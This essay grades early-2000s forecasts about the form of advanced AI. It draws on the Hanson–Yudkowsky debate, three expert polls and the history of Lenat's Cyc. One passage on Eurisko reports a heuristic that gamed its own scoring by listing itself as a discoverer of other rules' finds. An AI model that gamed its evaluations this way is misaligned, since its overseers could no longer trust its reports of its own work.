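# Scoring predictions from 2000 to 2016 about what form advanced AI would take

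## What was being forecast, and how a forecast can be graded

Between 2000 and 2016, a few researchers, economists and futurists tried to describe advanced artificial intelligence before anyone had built it. The dates they gave drew most of the attention, but many of them also made form forecasts, which are predictions about what advanced AI would be like or who would make it. Some expected a vast store of facts typed in by hand. Others expected a scanned human brain running as software, or a program that a handful of people would write and that would then rewrite itself. These descriptions can now be compared with working systems. They are worth grading separately from the dates, because a person who missed the year by decades may still have described the machine well.

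### The field in 2000

Around 2000, few AI researchers talked about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Muehlhauser (2016), who read histories of the field for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that researchers had mostly stopped discussing it by about 1973, when the founders' optimism had plainly proved wrong. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, but for "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow job, such as configuring computer orders. The people who still wanted to build general AI came to call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and formed a small specialty with its own conferences.

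Forecasters also had no obvious method to pick. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words used in abstracts of AI papers posted to a large preprint archive since 1993. "Data" and "performance" became more common, while "logic" and "rule" declined as researchers gave up on writing human knowledge down as rules, because any useful system needed too many of them. No single technique replaced the rules. Neural networks competed through the 1990s and 2000s with Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities), support vector machines (which sort examples by finding the best boundary between classes) and evolutionary algorithms. The archive holds only a fraction of the field's work, so the counts show the direction of these trends more reliably than their size.

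A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer tunes the weights on examples, so nobody writes the rules. This tuning is called training. The network produces an answer, the computer measures the error, each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and the cycle repeats. The idea goes back to the 1950s and had fallen out of favour more than once before 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto used it to win ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by more than ten percentage points. Other researchers then took up the method. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that anyone who had predicted in 2011 that it would become famous would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong".

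The year of a forecast matters because favouring neural networks was a minority position in 2005, but by 2015 their success was widely reported.

### The forecasters

Seven people supply most of the forecasts.

- Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, had led Cyc since 1984, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer one assertion at a time.
- Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, led OpenCog, a software project that aimed at general intelligence by joining separate components.
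- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that machine intelligence might well come from copying human brains into software.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a program that would improve its own design.
- Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine intelligence and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind.
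- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, extrapolated the growth of computing power and looked to the brain for AI's design.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

The seven forecasters are far from a random sample of informed opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the published AI predictions he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, and a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. Several of the seven belonged to overlapping circles. Hanson, for instance, was a research associate of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

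The fullest record of their disagreements is the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. It began in November 2008 as an exchange of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They argued again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI published the whole exchange as a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it becomes far more capable than everything else.

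Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people who improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the closest precedent in scale was the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted from a survey of earlier events.

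Both men made their predictions in passing, to support a claim about takeoff, rather than as a list to be checked. Readers still disagree about which of the two did better overall.

### Five questions

The form forecasts of the period, from the debate and elsewhere, mostly answer one of five questions.

| Question | One expectation | The rival expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the knowledge come from? | People enter facts and rules by hand | The machine learns from raw material |
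| How many parts does the system have? | Separately designed modules for memory, language, planning and so on | One general learning system |
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights into algorithms | Accumulated data and computing power, with many small improvements |
| Who builds it? | A small team with the right idea | Large, well-funded organisations |
| How many developers compete near the front? | One, which pulls away from the rest | Several, which stay close together |

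Some forecasts do not fit one column. Lenat, for example, expected hand-entered facts at first and machine learning later. Copying a brain would avoid the questions about knowledge, modules and algorithms, because the copy would take all three from the original brain.

In December 2026 the most capable AI systems were large neural networks. Companies first trained a network on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by humans, adjusting its weights until it could predict well what came next. They then trained it by trial and error. The network attempted problems, people or automatic checks scored the attempts, and training reinforced whatever led to high scores. Customers increasingly used the resulting systems as agents, which pursue a given goal through a series of actions, such as searching files or running code, and use each result in the next step. Agents often finished programming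 tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies selling such systems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used models from all three to draft the text of their RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### The surprise test

A forecast about a date can be checked when that date arrives. Forecasts about form usually have no such deadline, and they also tend to lack a probability. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old predictions that reached ten or more years ahead to learn how accurate such predictions are. He learned little, partly because the forecasters had seldom stated how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a bad record for someone who was 90% sure of each, but the expected result for someone who was 50%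 sure.

When forecasters didn't give numbers, we can compare two rivals instead of grading one alone. We use the surprise test to judge which rival's believers would have been more surprised by what happened.

With numbers the test is exact. Here is an invented example. In 2008 two forecasters consider whether the first widely useful AI will get most of its knowledge by learning from text. Anna gives this a probability of 60% and Boris gives it 20%. It happens. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the outcome favours Anna's view by a factor of 3. The same result is often put in bits, where an outcome to which someone gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise:

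- Anna: −log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.74 bits
- Boris: −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 bits
- Difference: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

Someone who had trusted Anna and Boris equally should now favour Anna's view by 3 to 1. This is a modest shift, since two heads in a row would favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 4 to 1. If the AI had not learned from text, the evidence would have favoured Boris by 2 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80% and Anna gave it 40%.

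The actual forecasters wrote prose, so a grader has to judge from their words what they would have expected to see. This judgment is the weak point of the method. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) attacked Yudkowsky for relying on it when he wrote that, compared with how history went, he came off better than Hanson in their debate. Jotto999 replied that opinions formed after the event are no forecasting track record at all. Zack M. Davis wrote, more precisely, in a comment on the essay that explaining why one's own view is "less surprised" by events is barely harder than rationalising the view in the first place.

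The objection is correct that a surprise test on five questions cannot show that anyone is a good forecaster. The test can still distinguish between two views on one question if both forecasters wrote down their expectations beforehand and those expectations conflict. It is of little use when a forecaster's position has to be reconstructed from hints.

Each forecast gets one of four grades. It held up if its main claim matches the systems and companies of December 2026 and they would have clearly surprised a believer in the rival claim more than a believer in the forecast. It partly held up if one substantial part came true and another did not. It failed if the rival claim describes the outcome better. It is not yet decided if the development it concerns has not happened, or if both sides could have expected what did happen.

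### How grading goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose the forecasts after learning the outcome. Muehlhauser observed that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed. In *futurist predictions*, Luu tried to avoid this by taking forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but every one of them had a poor record. Luu then added people remembered for having predicted well, so that there would be some successes to compare, and warned that this second group introduced bias. The selection of the seven forecasters here is biased in the same way to some degree, since people still read them partly because AI turned out to matter. Pairing each claim with a rival claim from the same years helps somewhat, and it also avoids crediting forecasters for predictions that everyone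 would have made.

Vague wording makes a forecast just as hard to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a measurement. Muehlhauser contrasts forecasts like this with one from 1964, which said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that can only pass IQ tests.

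When a prediction is vague enough, its grade depends on the grader. Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Finer grading scales don't fix this. Earlier volunteers had sorted Kurzweil's predictions into true, weakly true, cannot decide and so on, but people then disagreed about how generously to read the totals, as *dan luu on futurist predictions* shows. Strict grading can also be unfair. A comment in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that misunderstandings hurt the forecaster on average, because a randomly garbled prediction will usually be false. The sensible course is to grade the most specific thing a person wrote, in context, and to give slogans little weight whether they proved right or wrong.

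The last problem is grading too early. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI because, in their judgment, it had not arrived by early 2026. They also describe an ongoing dispute over whether larger versions of present systems will achieve AGI or whether the field needs a new approach. If a different method overtook neural networks on the way to human-level AI, some grades would have to change.

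Hao wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in 2019 that a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s. Domingos expected the 2020s to follow the same pattern, so the era of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) might soon end. This was a reasonable inference from the record. Seven years later, editors at the magazine suggested that large language models might be followed by more large language models, as TechTarget (2026) reported. The 2019 forecast looks poor so far, but the decade has three years left.

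## What three expert polls expected, 2009 to 2013

The seven forecasters were chosen partly with hindsight, so their views are a poor guide to what a well-informed person expected at the time. Three polls conducted between 2009 and 2013 are a better guide. Their organisers questioned people who worked on AI or had thought seriously about it. Besides asking when advanced AI would arrive, the organisers between them asked which techniques would matter, who would build it first and how closely it would resemble a brain.

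### Who answered

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the views of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for the small specialty of general AI. Six were PhD students and five held other academic posts. Most of the rest led research at independent organisations or technology firms, and one was a patent attorney. All but four did AI research.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) drew 35 responses at a conference that Bostrom's Oxford institute held in January 2011. About 41% of attendees seem to have responded. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were philosophers, computer scientists or AI researchers, and the rest came from fields as distant as literature and business.

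*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the last and largest of the three polls. Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Approached | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
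| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

The organisers defined human-level AI differently. Goertzel and colleagues asked about separate milestones, including the Turing test (passing for human in a written conversation) and scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that could replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition, a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

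### Which techniques would matter

Respondents at AGI-09 considered eight possible foundations for the first general AIs. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists seven specific techniques (neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems and a large base of hand-coded knowledge) and an "integrative design" that would combine several of them. No specific technique had strong support from more than a few respondents, though probability theory had the most. Respondents strongly agreed that combining many approaches would work better than concentrating on one, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that a majority favoured the integrative design.

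The integrative answer failed. Training a large neural network supplies most of the ability of the leading systems of 2026, although companies also connect the network to ordinary software such as search engines. Choosing neural networks in 2009 would have been a much better prediction than choosing a combination. The plurality answer, probability theory, is harder to grade. A language model does calculate a probability for every possible next word, but a researcher who named probability theory as a foundation in 2009 usually meant systems that reason with explicit probabilities, such as Bayesian networks. On that reading, this answer failed too.

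Support for the integrative option may also have been weaker than the majority suggests. It was the only option that excluded no approach, so a respondent torn between neural networks and logic could choose it without rejecting either. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the survey, was also building an integrative system himself.

Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a longer list of 17 research approaches and asked them to tick any number that "might contribute the most" to human-level AI. These are the main results, with headcounts calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 169 replies.

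| Approach | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% | 59 |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 |
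| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 30 |

A cognitive architecture is an arrangement of modules, such as a memory and a planner, designed to produce general intelligence together. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed scan of a particular brain as software. Bayesian networks came last on the full list. Their published share of 2.6% is probably a misprint, because no whole number of respondents would produce it. If it is even roughly right, Bayesian networks had far less support in this poll than probability theory had at AGI-09.

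This ranking was wrong. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which together explain most of what the systems of 2026 can do, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Cognitive science came first, but the builders of those systems relied much more on training than on any theory of how people think. Psychologists had helped develop neural networks in the 1980s, but the question was about future contributions. The error was small, since only four fewer people chose neural networks than chose each of the two approaches tied for second place. The respondents were right to rank logic low. Few of them still favored Lenat's plan to write knowledge down in a formal language, and few people at AGI-09 had chosen the hand-coded knowledge base.

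The 55 votes for completely unknown methods cannot yet be scored. The networks of 2026 differ in design from those of 2012, but they belong to a family the respondents knew. Whether that family is sufficient for general AI is still disputed. In 2025, Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* described a panel of hundreds of researchers who thought the field was pursuing general AI the wrong way.

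### What a ticked box can show

The 39.6% figure for neural networks is the share of respondents who ticked that box, not the probability they gave to neural networks. The shares in the full list add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. Someone nearly certain that neural networks would dominate and someone who thought they might help a little would both have ticked the box. The numerical form of the surprise test needs probabilities, which these answers don't provide.

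The shares also do not show which boxes people ticked together. The best description of 2026 would have been neural networks plus hardware plus data. Only 60 of the 169 respondents chose datasets, so at most 60, or about a third, chose all three. It is also possible that nobody did, because the three boxes received only 190 ticks in total, and 169 people could have produced that many without anyone ticking all three.

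The answers also depended much on which options the poll listed. In the comments in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Another believed in an overlay of logic, swarms and evolution, but left the "integrated cognitive architectures" box empty because the term did not seem to describe it. Müller and Bostrom called the options an "eclectic mix" and attached little significance to them. They had put the question first partly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before they guessed a date.

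Some answers are hard to reconcile. Thirty people ticked the box that no method would ever contribute to human-level AI. But when Müller and Bostrom next asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 10% chance of existing, only two people answered "never", and only seven did for a 50% chance. Some of the thirty may have skipped the dates. Others must have understood the box in a way the organisers did not intend, or ticked it carelessly.

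The totals are still useful as a baseline. No option on the long list had the support of half the respondents, so forecasters had no consensus to follow or defy. A person who backed neural networks in early 2013 agreed with about four in ten of these respondents, and deserves less credit than someone who did so in 2009, when no technique had more than a few firm supporters at AGI-09. The timing of the later poll also matters, because Müller and Bostrom sent their invitations around the time Hinton's group won the ImageNet competition or in the months after, before most of the field had absorbed the result.

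Some of the comments are more specific than the tick-box answers. Bart Selman, a computer scientist, thought that large amounts of data, growing processing power and AI techniques were together speeding up the field. This held up well. David Weinbaum wrote that no single approach would achieve human-level AI, and so far the evidence is against this. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, could imagine systems that drew on all of the world's information to advise people. He doubted there would be a market for systems that acted on their own at a human pace, and expected people to give them very little permission to do so. This partly held up. The advisory systems he imagined are quite like chatbots, but by 2026 customers were widely using agents. These three comments come from dozens, so they show the range of opinion better than they show who was a good forecaster.

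Sandberg and Bostrom did ask for probabilities. Four weeks before the February 2011 contest, their respondents estimated the chance that Watson, an IBM question-answering computer, would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. On the surprise test, this scores −log₂ 0.645 ≈ 0.63 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. The group favored the right outcome with only moderate confidence, although the machine and its opponents were already known.

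### Likeness to the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird.

This is about as near to no opinion as a group can get. If all three answers were equally popular, about 10.7 people would choose each. The usual measure of how far the counts stray from that is

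χ² = (8 − 10.7)²/10.7 + 2 × (12 − 10.7)²/10.7 ≈ 1.0

and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 61% of the time. The group as a whole therefore made no forecast that anyone can grade. The eight who chose emulation were wrong about the direction that AI took, and their answer failed. The choice between the other two is not yet decided, because both camps can claim the outcome. Artificial neural networks borrowed their basic idea from nerve cells, but engineers have developed them with little regard for how a brain works.

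The group's biological leanings showed more clearly in a free-text question, where Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Of the 24 answers they printed, nine named the intelligence or emulated brain of an animal, such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey, and three more named a young child. These respondents were describing a sufficient sign, so they were not strictly predicting that AI would pass through a mouse stage. Still, half of those quoted pictured AI progressing from simpler minds to ours. The systems of 2026 instead started from human writing, and became useful to programmers without first matching the abilities of a dog.

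One AGI-09 respondent had come closer to this, saying that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

Müller and Bostrom found a significant difference between groups only on brain emulation. Among people from the general AI conferences, 46% ticked it, while none of the 29 respondents from the most-cited authors did. If those 29 had ticked it at the whole sample's rate of 29%, the chance of none doing so would have been 0.71²⁹, or about 1 in 20,000, so this was not luck. The most-cited authors' answer held up, unlike that of the conference-goers. But being highly cited seems to have helped only on this point, since the most-cited authors did not differ significantly from the other groups on neural networks, hardware or data.

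### Money and builders

Goertzel and colleagues asked what would change if general AI research received $100 billion a year. Most respondents thought it would make little difference. According to AI Impacts, their predicted dates moved by only a few years, although a typo reduced the amount to $1 billion in some questions.

Several respondents expected so much money to do harm, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration" or because a rich field would suppress dissent. Others pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a costly government programme of the 1980s that had followed a single paradigm and failed. They preferred modest grants to many groups with different ideas. These worries reflected a belief among many respondents that general AI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and that money could not buy those breakthroughs.

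Goertzel and colleagues considered the doubts sincere because the doubters would have gained most from the funding. That is a fair point but not conclusive, since several respondents led independent organisations, which a crash programme might well have passed over in favour of large institutions.

The doubts about money proved wrong. Progress towards the systems of 2026 came with spending on the scale the question described, much of it on computing hardware. The respondents had apparently pictured the money going to scholars, and none of the reasons Goertzel and colleagues reported concerns the price of computation. The respondents were partly right about breakthroughs, because a small university group did change the direction of the field in 2012, but large organisations were needed to turn that result into the products of 2026.

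The respondents were answering a question about 2009, and nobody tested what a crash programme would have done that year. If a government had spent $100 billion on the most popular technique at the conference, the money would have gone to probability theory. It was therefore reasonable to fear that a crash programme would fund the wrong method, though the respondents' general distrust of money was unreasonable.

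The Oxford respondents gave probabilities for who would build human-level AI first. Their estimates for industry, academia and the military or government were about equal, with no statistically significant difference. They generally gave lower probabilities to small independent groups and open-source projects. One person remarked that government and military AI draws on industry and universities. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably quickly take over a breakthrough of strategic interest.

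This answer partly held up. The respondents were right to rate large organisations as more likely than small ones, but companies, not universities or armies, build the leading systems. Someone who had split all the probability equally among the three large categories would have had log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of surprise at seeing industry lead. The grade is provisional because the question was about a machine that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, and people still dispute whether one exists.

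### Who did not answer

The respondents all volunteered, and those in the first two polls had already chosen to attend a conference on the subject. AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants experts, but thinks they were probably also "highly selected for being optimistic" about when human-level AI would come. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that theirs was an "already self-selected group" and that visitors who came together probably shared opinions. Thirty-five forms from such a group contain less information than 35 independent ones would.

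In the largest poll, enthusiasm also affected who replied. Participants in the general AI conferences made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom approached but 42% of those who replied, while the Greek researchers' share fell from 46% to 15%. About 33 of the 49 ticks for brain emulation came from the general AI conferences, so the overall figure of 29% mostly reflects how many of those participants replied. The figure for neural networks depends less on who replied, because the groups did not differ significantly on it.

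Sceptics had a reason not to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether they thought differently. Three answered, and the dates they gave were no later than the average for their groups. Three answers are too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates, so it is unclear whether the majority who never replied would have favoured other techniques.

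## Cyc and the forecast that knowledge must be entered by hand

By the first poll, in 2009, few AI researchers still expected people to enter a machine's knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat had been directing such an effort for 25 years. He predicted that people would first have to write down a large stock of common sense in a formal language, and that a machine that held enough of it would then read and learn the rest without help. He had come to this view after two of his own programs stopped producing new ideas.

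### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat's doctoral project of 1976, the Automated Mathematician (AM), started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing more. For example, when AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic had it try a slightly looser version. AM varied and combined its concepts, kept the ones its rules scored as interesting, and arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, though Lenat supplied the familiar names. Then it drifted into trivial arithmetic. Lenat estimated that a discovery typically drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that a heuristic typically helped with about two dozen discoveries. So AM could make roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics, and it had no way to invent new heuristics.

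Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify heuristics just as AM had modified mathematical concepts. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*. After many nights of simulated combat he had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and loaded with small missiles, while typical opponents brought about 20 large ships. He won, and won again in 1982 under changed rules. But every morning during the simulations he had deleted bad heuristics and added better ones, and he credited himself with 60% of the first victory. One of Eurisko's own heuristics had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. Like AM, Eurisko eventually ran out of useful discoveries, because each of its rules for inventing rules was good for only a dozen or so uses.

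Lenat might have concluded that the design was wrong. He concluded that the program knew too little. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. People seldom get stuck the way these programs did, because when their specialist knowledge fails they fall back on general knowledge or borrow from a distant subject. A doctor who is out of ideas can think of the disease as an enemy army and ask how to contain it.
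2. People learn something new by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences. The more they know, the more they can learn.
3. A program that starts with almost nothing has nothing to compare new information with, so it learns slowly or not at all.
4. Books can't fill the gap, since their authors leave out whatever every reader knows.
5. People must therefore write in the missing common sense first.

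Lenat liked to compare entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. People would enter facts until the machine could learn more by reading, and once it had read what humans knew, it would run its own experiments. He dismissed the alternatives, including neural networks, as attempts to get a free lunch.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. That step plausibly describes how an adult learns a new fact, but Lenat treated it as a limit on all learning, which makes it hard to explain how babies learn. He had also tested only programs that searched through symbolic rules. Their failure was good evidence about that kind of program but weak evidence about neural networks, which learn differently.

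### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American computer companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His team started with encyclopedia articles. An article on coke, the fuel, took three sentences, but the facts it left out took far longer to write down. These included the facts that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuel stores energy for use at another time or place, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the ingredients.

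Lenat and colleagues also used a pair of sentences that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had suggested: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader infers that Wellington had heard the news and was still alive. For Cyc to infer it, somebody has to enter facts and rules such as these, here simplified and put into English:

- Fact A: Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death.
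- Fact B: Napoleon died on St Helena.
- Fact C: Wellington was in England at the time.
- Rule 1: Whoever reacts to an event is aware of it.
- Rule 2: Whoever is aware of an event either witnessed it or heard of it afterwards.
- Rule 3: A witness is at the place where the event happens.
- Rule 4: Nobody is in two places at once.
- Rule 5: Whoever hears of an event afterwards is alive after it.

Fact A and rule 1 imply that Wellington was aware of Napoleon's death. By rule 2, he either witnessed it or heard of it. Facts B and C, with rules 3 and 4, show that he did not witness it, so he must have heard of it. By rule 5, he therefore outlived Napoleon.

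In Cyc, each line is a formula. Rule 1 would look something like (implies (reactsTo ?X ?E) (awareOf ?X ?E)), where ?X stands for any person and ?E for any event. The software applies the rule without any judgment. It finds a stored fact that matches the first half, substitutes "Wellington" for ?X and "Napoleon's death" for ?E, and adds the second half as a new fact. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat credited philosophers of a century ago and earlier with the formal language that lets a mechanical procedure reach the same conclusions a person would.

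Some everyday knowledge fits this scheme badly. Birds fly, but penguins don't, so Cyc's builders let a rule hold by default until a more specific fact overrides it. "Wellington is alive" was true in 1821 but is false today, so they sorted assertions into thousands of contexts. The general reasoning program was so slow on a large collection of facts that they wrote more than 1,100 specialised programs for particular kinds of question, and in 2010 they switched the general one off.

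### Forty years of data entry

The 1985 plan included a labour estimate. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year,

30,000 person-days / 200 = 150 person-years,

which a staff of 15 could finish in a decade. They also expected the work to get easier. Each new article then required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about one entry for every ten articles.

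| Year | Assertions in Cyc | Money and labour | What Lenat expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | 150 person-years, estimated | Most of a desk encyclopedia within about ten years |
| 1995 | 1 million | About 100 person-years to re-enter them after a redesign | Learning by reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | $60 million by 2002 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help |
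| 2015 | 15 million | – | A pump already "95% primed" |
| Early 2020s | 30 million | $200 million and 2,000 person-years | Help from language models with reading |

Yuxi Liu gave the final totals in an obituary for the project, published in *Yuxi on the Wired* in April 2025. Counts of assertions are a rough measure of knowledge, because one general rule can replace millions of specific assertions. For example, 10,000 named groups of animals yield about 50 million facts like "no mouse is a moose", and a single rule about separate branches of the family tree covers nearly all of them.

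In 1991, Lenat predicted that Cyc would gain more from reading than from its human tutors once it held about ten million facts, which he expected to happen in 1994 or 1995. Cyc passed ten million some twenty years late, and people were still checking every new assertion by hand in 2023. This counts against Lenat's theory as well as his timetable, because Cyc reached the threshold without any change in how it learned.

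By 2001 the target had moved to 100 million, which Lenat took to be about what a typical person knows. Cyc grew from 1 million in 1995 to 30 million around 2022, doubling every five or six years, and at that pace it would reach 100 million in the early 2030s. A defender could still say that Cyc needs that much hand-entered knowledge before it can learn on its own. This is hard to refute, but one threshold has already failed, so a defender would need some independent reason to expect the next one to be different.

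### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the renamed symbols

In December 2008 Cyc became a side issue in the debate about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, but thought Lenat had wasted his time since. Hanson replied, in his book with Yudkowsky, that anyone who rates Eurisko so highly should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it about the importance of knowledge. Hanson found that lesson reasonable and thought Cyc's knowledge collection was unrivaled in size, scope and integration. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, he argued, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's collection and translate it into their own formats. But he also wrote that Cyc held too small a fraction of common sense to give much reason to expect human-level AI soon.

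Yudkowsky answered that most of what Cyc contained was "fake knowledge". He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all its English names with arbitrary symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before, because its symbols are tied to positions and moves. Cyc might retain real knowledge of the number four and some simple mathematical objects, but he called the rest "bogus".

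We can apply the test to the Wellington example by renaming Napoleon G1, Wellington G2 and "outlived" G3. The chain of inference runs as before and ends with "G2 G3 G1". That line no longer tells a reader anything about a general or a death, which suggests that the reader had been supplying most of the meaning. Nothing in the eight lines distinguishes Wellington from anyone else who was in England and reacted to a death on St Helena.

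Hanson replied that the test was unfair because replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random symbol would also destroy that person's ability to converse. A reader of the blog made a better objection, using an analogy from cryptography. A short coded message can have many meanings, but a long enough one usually has only one. Similarly, a large enough web of relations between arbitrary symbols might fit only the real world. On this view, Cyc's symbols lacked meaning only because there were too few connections between them.

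Hanson also said in the comments that AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc's contents were much more orderly. Another participant came close to describing what happened by asking, apparently as a challenge, whether Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that skipped curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, then to Google Books and the open web.

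Hanson's import forecast failed, because no leading developer built its system on Cyc's knowledge. Developers could have used it, since Lenat's company, Cycorp, gave away part of the collection as OpenCyc until 2017 and sold access to the rest. But they had little use for it once their systems could learn from prose. Yudkowsky's judgment of Cyc proved correct, although he didn't predict in this exchange what would work instead.

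In July 2011, after the debate at Jane Street Capital, Hanson still cited Lenat's lesson from Eurisko as evidence that content matters most, but he admitted that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast". He wrote that Cyc perhaps needed more content, or that Lenat had perhaps chosen the wrong content or format. This honest reading of the evidence left Lenat's specific forecast without much support, since Cyc's format was what set it apart from a library.

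### The rival bet on predicting text

Two researchers outside the debate made the clearest contrary forecast. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who supervised Shane Legg's doctoral work, launched a prize with a €50,000 fund for compressing a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist in Florida, had argued since the 1990s that compressing text was a test of AI. Both expected that a program would have to acquire knowledge about whatever a text describes in order to predict the text well.

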